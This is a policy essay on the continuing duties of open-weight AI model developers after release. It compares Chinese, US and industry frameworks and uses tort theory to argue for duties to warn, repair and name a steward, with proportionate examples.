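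According to Tse and colleagues' summary, the committee wants developers and open-source communities to write shared rules, tell users about a model's risks and their own security responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. None of this requires control over the copies, but the warnings and prohibitions would reach later users only if each re-upload included them. Xu and colleagues found that most use restrictions disappear within two generations of derivatives.

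The framework also asks companies to build safety into every stage from design to "exit", according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report from state radio. Exit can't be the final stage for an open-weight model, because its copies keep running. An official quoted in the same report wants testing throughout a system's life, with companies' own assessments backed by outside checks and government inspections. For open weights, outside testers could keep testing even after the developer loses interest or closes.

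The framework doesn't appear to bind anyone. Its stated purpose is to build a practical consensus on AI risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, called the previous version "not a binding regulatory document", though they thought it might preview future standards. TC260 also published guidelines on responding to AI security incidents in September 2025. According to AI Safety in China, a revision of the country's Cybersecurity Law that soon followed created no new binding duties for AI developers.

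Binding Chinese regulations from 2023 require a company that offers generative AI to the public in China to act when it finds illegal output, for example by stopping it, retraining the model and reporting the problem to the authorities. These duties apply to whoever runs the service, who can reasonably be expected to have the control they require. A firm that hosts someone else's open-weight model for the Chinese public has these duties, while a developer that only publishes weights probably doesn't.

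### A possible exemption in Chinese courts

A Chinese developer has another reason to disclose risks. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on how courts should handle AI disputes. According to the opinion, which a lawyer quotes in 虎嗅网's *最高法发布人工智能纠纷案件意见 开源AI软件责任豁免需满足功能与风险披露要求* (2026), courts may clear a developer of tort liability when someone else uses its code modules for AI development to cause harm, if the developer had provided the modules free and open source and publicly explained their functions and security risks.

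The lawyer checked the licences of several leading Chinese models and doubts that they would qualify. The licences of DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 disclaim responsibility without explaining any risks. But the court asks for a public explanation, and the passage quoted doesn't require it to be in the licence, so a model card or technical report might be enough. Whether weights count as "code modules" at all is harder to settle, and resembles the dispute over whether they are software under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

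The opinion directs courts to consider a developer's safety measures and how much it disclosed, but doesn't expressly require developers to update their disclosures. A developer that published an advisory after learning of a serious flaw would presumably have a stronger defence than one that kept quiet. This could encourage continuing disclosure without a separate duty to warn.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

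The framework by Tse and colleagues is voluntary, but it deals more directly with the loss of control than the laws do. It adapts an earlier framework from Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which relied on measures such as identity checks and filters on a company's own servers. For open weights, the new framework moves most of the work to before release and sorts models into three zones:

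- Green: the developer can release the weights, because the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone maliciously fine-tunes the model.
- Yellow: the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages.
- Red: the developer suspends the release.

For Tse and colleagues, a model's zone depends on its abilities, where people might run it, who might misuse it and how well society could withstand the harm. They want developers to judge an open model by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced team could make from it. An open model can therefore cross a red line at a lower capability level than a hosted one.

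So a model could change zone after release even though its weights stay the same. A new fine-tuning method could move it from yellow to red. Faster browser updates could make the same hacking ability less dangerous. If a released model becomes red, the framework calls for "ecosystem-level responses", since the developer can no longer suspend anything.

This is the right direction, but the rule is too vague to act on because it doesn't specify who decides that a model has become red, how often anyone should check, or who must do what next. The framework relies on hubs to check identities and monitor usage. Hubs could check new downloaders, but this wouldn't affect existing copies, and they can't monitor a model on a private computer. The framework also leaves open who is responsible for harmful modifications. Unless tasks are assigned, every company could reasonably expect another one to respond.

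Suppose a model that attacks browsers became red. A workable version of the rule might ask the developer to alert browser makers, the hubs to stop distributing the model, and hosting companies to block the relevant requests. Browser makers, hubs and hosting companies each control something the developer doesn't.

The framework's practical example is the staged release of GLM-5.3, in which Z.AI published the weights last. Z.AI could have stopped the release at any point before then, but afterwards it had the same limited options as any other open-weight developer.

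The staged release gave some defenders time to prepare, but no comparison shows how much harm it prevented. Z.AI also co-wrote the framework that presents the release as an example. Because each release can look safe by itself while the total risk grows, Tse and colleagues want developers to review their thresholds periodically.

### DeepSeek, Meta and the Partnership on AI

DeepSeek published its own policy on 3 December 2026, which TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes as setting conditions for future releases. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, explains the policy's three levels. DeepSeek can release a model's weights if its assessed risk is below that of the strongest open-weight reference model (L1). If the risk is at least that high but below that of a set of frontier models, the model must meet extra conditions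 (L2). At the highest level (L3), DeepSeek must document a sufficient margin of safety or keep the weights private.

Relative thresholds like these can rise over time. Suppose the strongest open model scores 60 on some measure of dangerous ability, and the frontier models score 80. DeepSeek meets the extra conditions for L2 and releases a model that scores 70. If that model becomes the new open-weight reference, a later model that scores 69 would qualify for L1 instead of L2. DeepSeek might choose its reference models to avoid this. It also says it will cancel a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable, which could act as an absolute limit.

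DeepSeek's existing ethics committee, which has at least seven members, oversees the policy. The company promises a model card with every general-purpose release. It also commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate its V4-Pro-0813 model independently, and Concordia published the results on 25 November. Developers could realistically have a continuing duty to repeat such evaluations as fine-tuning methods and tools improve, because the evaluator needs only the weights.

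Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) argues that releasing models openly lets the company learn about risks from the community's independent assessments. Those assessments can teach Meta about a model's abilities, but the community, like Meta, can't see private misuse, and learning about a danger doesn't remove it. Meta has since replaced that framework with its Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2. Tse and colleagues cite the new version as an example of a developer acknowledging that methods for monitoring open weights after release are still underdeveloped.

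The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, divides the work among many organisations. Its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) extends its earlier advice to hosting services, app makers and people who adapt models. The Partnership's workshop with GitHub produced 15 strategies, ten for preventing harm, two for detecting it and three for responding to it.

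The group's example is sexual images of people made without their consent. Developers can screen the training data, makers of derivative models can add filters, hubs can remove models built for this purpose, and apps can let victims report images. Social media companies can limit the spread of images that are still made. Unlike the red-zone rule, this approach gives several organisations specific things to do.

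One of the three responses is to set policies for decommissioning (retiring) a model. A hosting company can decommission the copy on its servers, but the original developer may be able to do little more than withdraw the model and issue a notice.

### How the instruments compare

| Instrument | Legal force | Trigger | Continuing duty | Open-weight exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | None (vetoed) | Training above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Shutdown ability, yearly reviews, incident reports in 72 hours | Shutdown covers only models the developer controls |
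| SB 53 | Binding in California | Training above 10²⁶ operations; framework duties also require $500 million in revenue | Follow and review the framework, report incidents in 15 days | None |
| RAISE Act | Binding in New York from January 2027 | Close to SB 53 | Follow a framework, report incidents in 72 hours | None |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Voluntary draft | Foreseeable misuse | Collect information about misuse and respond | None, but it recognises the limits after release |
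| TC260 framework | Apparently not binding | AI risks at any stage | Disclose risks, specify prohibited uses, agree on shared rules | None, but it has advice for open models |
| Chinese court opinion | Guidance for courts | A tort claim | None stated, but disclosure can reduce liability | Possible exemption for free open-source code |
| Tse and colleagues | Voluntary | The model's risk zone | Monitor indirectly; ecosystem-level responses if the model becomes red | Written for open weights |
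| DeepSeek's policy | Company policy | A planned release | Manage risks throughout the model's life | Separate levels for releasing weights |
| Meta's 2025 framework | Company policy | The model's contribution to a threat | Learn from outside assessments | None |
| Partnership on AI guidance | Voluntary | Misuse or an incident | Monitor, report, plan for decommissioning | Divides tasks among developers, hosts and others |

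The differences matter most when a danger becomes known before it has hurt anyone. Suppose a large American company releases a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. A year later, researchers show that a cheap new fine-tuning method lets the model give expert help with a biological weapon, but nobody has used it that way.

The company would probably have no incident to report in California, because the catastrophic risk hasn't caused harm, and probably none in New York either. It would have to act on the researchers' finding only if it had promised to in its own published framework. Under the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework, the model might be rated red, and the company could warn health authorities and the firms that make DNA to order. But the framework is voluntary, so nobody could penalise the company for staying silent.

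## How far should a developer's responsibility continue?

Existing laws often let a developer stay silent about a danger it discovers after release, so what it should do is partly an ethical question. It is reasonable to expect a developer to keep looking for serious dangers and to warn whoever can act on them. But meeting these duties does too little to make up for a reckless release.

### Does responsibility follow control?

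In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) argues that people should be responsible for the choices they control. Buytaert founded Drupal, free software for building websites. If someone runs a fraudulent website on Drupal, that person is responsible for the fraud, because the Drupal project doesn't control the site. Likewise, the developer of an open-weight model is responsible for its training and release, and a model hub is responsible for the checks it runs on files. A company that builds an agent is responsible for whether the agent may delete things without a person's approval, and users are responsible for deliberate misuse.

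Under this principle, each duty falls to someone who can perform it. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) extends the list of responsible parties to banks that block suspicious payments and suppliers that control the ingredients for weapons. The article objects to making developers liable for what other people do with a model, because closed developers can comply much more easily than open ones. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) raises the same objection to broad monitoring duties.

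Even on Buytaert's view, a developer's responsibility doesn't end at release. When someone privately reports a security hole in Drupal, the project's security team keeps it secret while preparing a fix, then publishes an advisory. The team controls the fix and the announcement but not the websites that need the fix, and a model developer is in much the same position.

The principle works less well when control passes to someone who can't or won't use it responsibly. A criminal who attacks a hospital is responsible for the attack, but that doesn't protect the hospital. Honest people may also struggle to use a model responsibly. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that people who modify a model may know too little about it to identify the risks they add, while its original developer can't foresee every modification. They expect regulators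 will need to make original developers reduce the risks of modification, and they would add duties for some modifiers who could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

### Does everything depend on the decision to release?

A developer has the most power over a model just before publishing its weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that irreversibility makes everything a developer does before release more important. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends releasing in stages and publishing the weights only if no substantial harm has emerged after enough time. Thinking Machines, a developer of open models, commits to staged releases and support for defenders in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*.

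In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel want stricter conditions for more capable models. In *Beyond the Binary*, they accept that some future models may never be safe enough to publish.

Supporters of openness also care about the release decision, but they would restrict fewer releases. Buytaert would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. AI Frontiers would accept a requirement for outside evaluation and a documented decision. The main dispute is whether developers should have to show that a release is safe, as Özcan and colleagues want, or governments should have to show that it is dangerous, as Buytaert wants.

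Comparing a model with existing tools has the same weakness as DeepSeek's relative thresholds, because each release can look harmless while the total risk grows. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed about as well, so each developer could say that its release added little.

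Even a careful release decision can't settle what a developer should do later. A company that tested its model thoroughly in 2027 may still discover in 2028 that the model confuses micrograms with milligrams.

### What an impossible duty leaves behind

Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, and a developer cannot recall every copy of its released weights, so it has no duty to do so. But this does not rule out duties it can still fulfil, such as warning people.

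In *What is Tort Law For?*, the legal philosopher John Gardner argues that the reasons for a duty can remain after it is too late to perform it, and can then support a new duty to do the next-best thing. This "continuity thesis" offers a reason why a developer's responsibility should continue after release.

Gardner takes an example from the philosopher Neil MacCormick. A parent promises to take the children to the beach today, but a student gets into serious trouble and the parent spends the day helping. The parent can no longer keep the promise, but should still take the children tomorrow, or perhaps to an ice rink if the weather stays bad. Although an obligation to go today is either performed or not, going later can partly satisfy the reasons for it, such as sparing the children disappointment.

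The next-best action depends on what the original duty was for. Suppose a bus passenger has to pay before travelling, but by mistake rides further than the fare allows. It is too late to pay in advance, but if the rule exists so that the bus company gets its money, the passenger should pay the difference afterwards.

Gardner wasn't writing about AI, but the same reasoning applies to model weights. A recall is meant to protect people from injury. The next-best way to do that is to warn the makers of medical apps about the dosage flaw and offer a repair, or to tell browser makers about a model that can attack browsers. Taking down the download page is a poor substitute if everyone who wants the model already has it, even though it may look more like a recall.

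One difficulty is that Gardner mainly explains what people owe after a wrong, and a developer that released a model carefully may have done nothing wrong. But the thesis also covers justified breaches, like the parent's. Gardner adds that some transactions become wrongful only if people leave them uncorrected. Keeping money that someone paid you by mistake is a plausible example. Similarly, a careful release could be blameless at the time but become wrong later if the developer hides a danger it has discovered.

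In a Jotwell review of work by the legal scholar Sandy Steel, Keating (2019) sets out a deeper objection. A breach may simply end a duty, since, in Steel's words, "there is no duty not to kill the killed". The wrong also seems to create new reasons. Everyone has a duty not to take a farmer's peaches, but only the person who takes them owes the farmer compensation. Oberdiek (2024), in *Wrongs, Remedies, and the Persistence of Reasons*, defends Gardner's thesis against several scholars who argue that it neglects the role of wrongdoing. If these critics are right, a developer that has done nothing wrong may have no special duties.

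Steel replies, as Keating reports it, that the same *value* can support both the original duty and the later one. Personal autonomy is a reason not to injure someone and also to repair the injury, because an unrepaired injury continues to limit the victim's life. After a death, there may be no way left to serve that value, which would explain why some duties end when they are breached. For the dosage flaw, the value is patients' health, which a warning can still protect.

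This reply explains why *someone* should warn the app makers, but not why the developer should. Keating reports that Steel also thinks continuity explains only part of the duty to compensate. The rest of the case for the duty to warn is that the developer put the model into circulation, probably benefited from doing so, knows the model well and controls the page where users would look for a notice. None of these reasons requires the developer to be at fault. A hiker who accidentally knocks a rock onto a mountain road should warn drivers, even if the path was badly maintained. Peng and colleagues also separate responsibility from blame in their case for looking after datasets.

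A company might use such duties to excuse a reckless release, by telling its board that the model is risky but that the company will monitor it and publish advisories. On Gardner's account this is a mistake. What Gardner calls "breach-plus-correction" is never equivalent to doing what one should have done in the first place, because the next-best action always leaves some of the original reasons unsatisfied.

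When deciding whether to release a model, a company should count only the harm that later measures can prevent. Suppose it expects the model to cause 100 units of harm, 40 from flaws and 60 from misuse. If repairs reach half the users, they prevent about 20 units of the harm from flaws. Attackers won't install the repairs, so the company should base its decision on the remaining 80 units rather than halve the total to 50.

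### What should trigger a duty?

A developer could try to keep more control through its licence. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) proposes "Modifiable" licences that would let a developer add restrictions, require users to switch to a newer version, or revoke the licence entirely. The developer would have to act in good faith to prevent harm or liability, treat similar users alike, and give them a reasonable time to comply. Anyone who had passed the model on would also have to pass on notice of any change.

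Their example is a model that analyses body movement to prevent accidents at work. Its developer learns that others are using it to analyse how people walk for mass surveillance, and bans that use. The developer then finds that the model disadvantages women when employers use it to decide which workers need a break, so the developer bans gait analysis altogether and offers software that addresses the bias. If the developer found a hidden harmful behaviour in the model, it could revoke the licence. Users would have 30 days to comply each time.

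Revoking a model's licence wouldn't stop a criminal, but it could work better than an advisory when a model has a flaw, because a company that ignores safety notices may still worry about using software illegally. However, users would lose some of the permanence that makes open weights attractive. A hospital, for example, could spend months testing a model and then lose the right to use it.

The proposals differ in whom they rely on and what would prompt action:

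| Proposal | Who has the main duties | What prompts action | What the duties scale with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buytaert | Whoever controls each choice | A harm that person could prevent | Control |
| Gagnon and colleagues | The developer and everyone who passes the model on | Good-faith concern about harm or liability | Seriousness of the problem and difficulty of fixing it |
| Williams and colleagues | The original developer, and perhaps some modifiers | Modifications that raise the risk | Level of risk |
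| Tse and colleagues | The developer, then hubs and others | A planned release, or a new risk rating | Capability compared with closed models |
| *Beyond the Binary* | Mainly the developer, before release | A planned release | Capability and demonstrated safety |

Credible evidence of a new and serious danger is the best trigger for duties after release, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Evidence could count as credible if someone else can reproduce the result, and the developer can check this on its own copy of the model. The most capable models also need regular tests, because a duty that depended entirely on reports would reward developers for not looking for dangers, as tort law sometimes does.

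If the trigger for warnings is too sensitive, people will stop reading them. *When the Model Retires* (2026) cites earlier research showing that users of software libraries frequently ignore notices that a feature will be removed. A company that hosts a model can force users to pay attention by switching it off. OpenAI, for example, scheduled GPT-4 and five other models to shut down on 23 October 2026. Downloaded weights keep working, so their developer has to rely on the notice alone to persuade people.

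If a developer sends 50 notices a year and only two require users to act, someone who ignores them all will be right 96% of the time. The developer should therefore keep minor changes in a separate log and publish a safety advisory only when people need to act, stating the action in the first line.

### How long should it last?

A time limit makes sense for repairs, which take money and skilled staff. A developer could promise repairs for a stated period, much as software makers do.

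Giving warnings takes far less work than supporting a model, so the duty to warn should last longer. If a developer learns of a deadly flaw a month after support ends, keeping quiet would be hard to justify. A developer should keep a working contact address and pass on serious warnings for as long as it exists and the warnings could still help someone.

This duty could last for decades, but it wouldn't require decades of testing. In practice, it would end once another warning would be redundant. For example, browser makers that already test their software against much stronger models don't need another report about an old one.

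### Capability, reach and resources

Tse and colleagues base how much a developer should do on how capable its model is compared with the best closed models. Releasing a more capable model requires the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. For a model that is about as capable, the developer should follow standard evaluation methods and share safety guidance. Models well below that level need only simplified evaluation and self-governance.

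Comparing a model with others is more useful before release than after it, because a model can stay just as dangerous after better ones come out. The developer's duties after release should depend more on what the model can do and how many people it could affect.

The developer's resources matter too. Exempting every small developer would overlook the risk that a small team releases a dangerous model, but giving all developers the same duties would keep many of them from releasing models. Buytaert warns that rules only the largest companies can meet could protect those companies from competition without making anyone safer.

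A better approach is to decide what needs to be done from the danger, and then consider who can afford to do it. As a rough test, a measure is worth requiring if

p × H × r > C

where p is the chance that the danger is real, H is the harm it would cause, r is the share of that harm the measure would prevent, and C is the measure's cost. Here are some invented figures:

| Measure | p | H | r | Expected benefit | C |
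|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn app makers about the dosage flaw | 0.5 | $10 million | 0.4 | $2 million | $20,000 |
| Tell browser makers about the attacks | 0.5 | $10 million | 0.3 | $1.5 million | $10,000 |
| Retrain the model to refuse the attacks | 0.5 | $10 million | 0.01 | $50,000 | $300,000 |

Injury can be valued only crudely in money, and nobody will know these values precisely. But the last two measures address the same danger, and their values of r differ enough to show which is better. Even a rich company would do little good by retraining a model that attackers already have. If a small developer can't afford a measure that passes the test, a hub or public institute could help. A developer that can foresee needing this help should look for a partner before release, or release the model less openly.

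Another objection is that only careful companies will accept any of these duties. Özcan and colleagues report that within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models without presenting evaluations comparable to OpenAI's. The US government has a voluntary safety review for AI models, but Tech Policy Press reports that it apparently excludes open-weight ones. A company that publishes its models' faults may even look less safe than a rival that says nothing.

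This objection has limited force for flaws, because a careful company protects its own users whatever its rivals do. It is much stronger for misuse capabilities, because attackers can choose the careless company's model. Some of the work should therefore not depend on the developer's goodwill. A public institute can test any model whose weights it can download, hubs can require a contact address for popular models, and businesses can refuse to buy products built on models without a stated support period.

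### Three developers

Suppose three developers have released model weights. A large company released one of the most capable open-weight models. People download it two million times a month, and the company also sells access to it. A university group of three researchers released a small model that summarises medical notes in a minority language. It has had 4,000 downloads, and the group's grant ends in two years. A start-up released a model that became popular with app makers and still has 300 public derivatives, but the company closed last year.

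A proportionate set of duties might look like this:

| | Large company | University group | Closed start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Get outside tests and release in stages | Test for the intended use and set up a contact address that will outlast the grant | Should have named a steward and given it the tests and training records |
| Looking for dangers | Search the hubs monthly and retest twice a year | Investigate credible reports | The steward, hub or a public institute investigates reports |
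| Warnings | Publish advisories and contact hosts, makers of derivatives and potential victims | Put a notice on the model's page and email known users | The steward or hub posts a notice |
| Repairs | Publish corrected weights during a stated support period | Recommend safer settings or another model, and repair the weights if practical | The steward or a volunteer repairs the model if possible |

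Suppose someone finds the dosage flaw in all three models. The large company should confirm it within days and tell the app makers it can identify to switch off the affected feature. It should then repair the weights and check whether popular derivatives have adopted the repair. It doesn't have to trace private copies or guarantee that everyone updates.

The university researchers could probably confirm the flaw and post a warning in a day or two. If they can't afford to retrain the model, they can take down the weights, leave the page up and recommend a better-maintained alternative. After the grant ends, the university should still forward serious reports to someone who understands the model.

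Being small wouldn't excuse the group if its model could give expert help with a biological weapon. The group should have restricted who could use such a model from the start. If it discovered this capability only after release, it should privately alert the national authorities at once, which requires almost no resources.

The start-up is the hardest case because no company remains to perform its duties. If it named a steward, the steward takes over. Otherwise, a former engineer who still has the password to the hub account should post a warning after learning that patients are at risk, since this would take only a few minutes. A company that bought the start-up's assets, including the model's page, would be even better placed to act. If nobody can be reached, the hub should post the notice and show it on the pages of the 300 derivatives.

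Repairing the start-up's model may be much harder. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) points out that people can keep improving a model from its weights, but can't rebuild it with a different mix of training data if its developer never released the necessary materials. If fine-tuning didn't fix the dosage flaw, a volunteer might have to retrain the model from scratch. Without those materials, the best remaining option would be to tell app makers to switch to another model.
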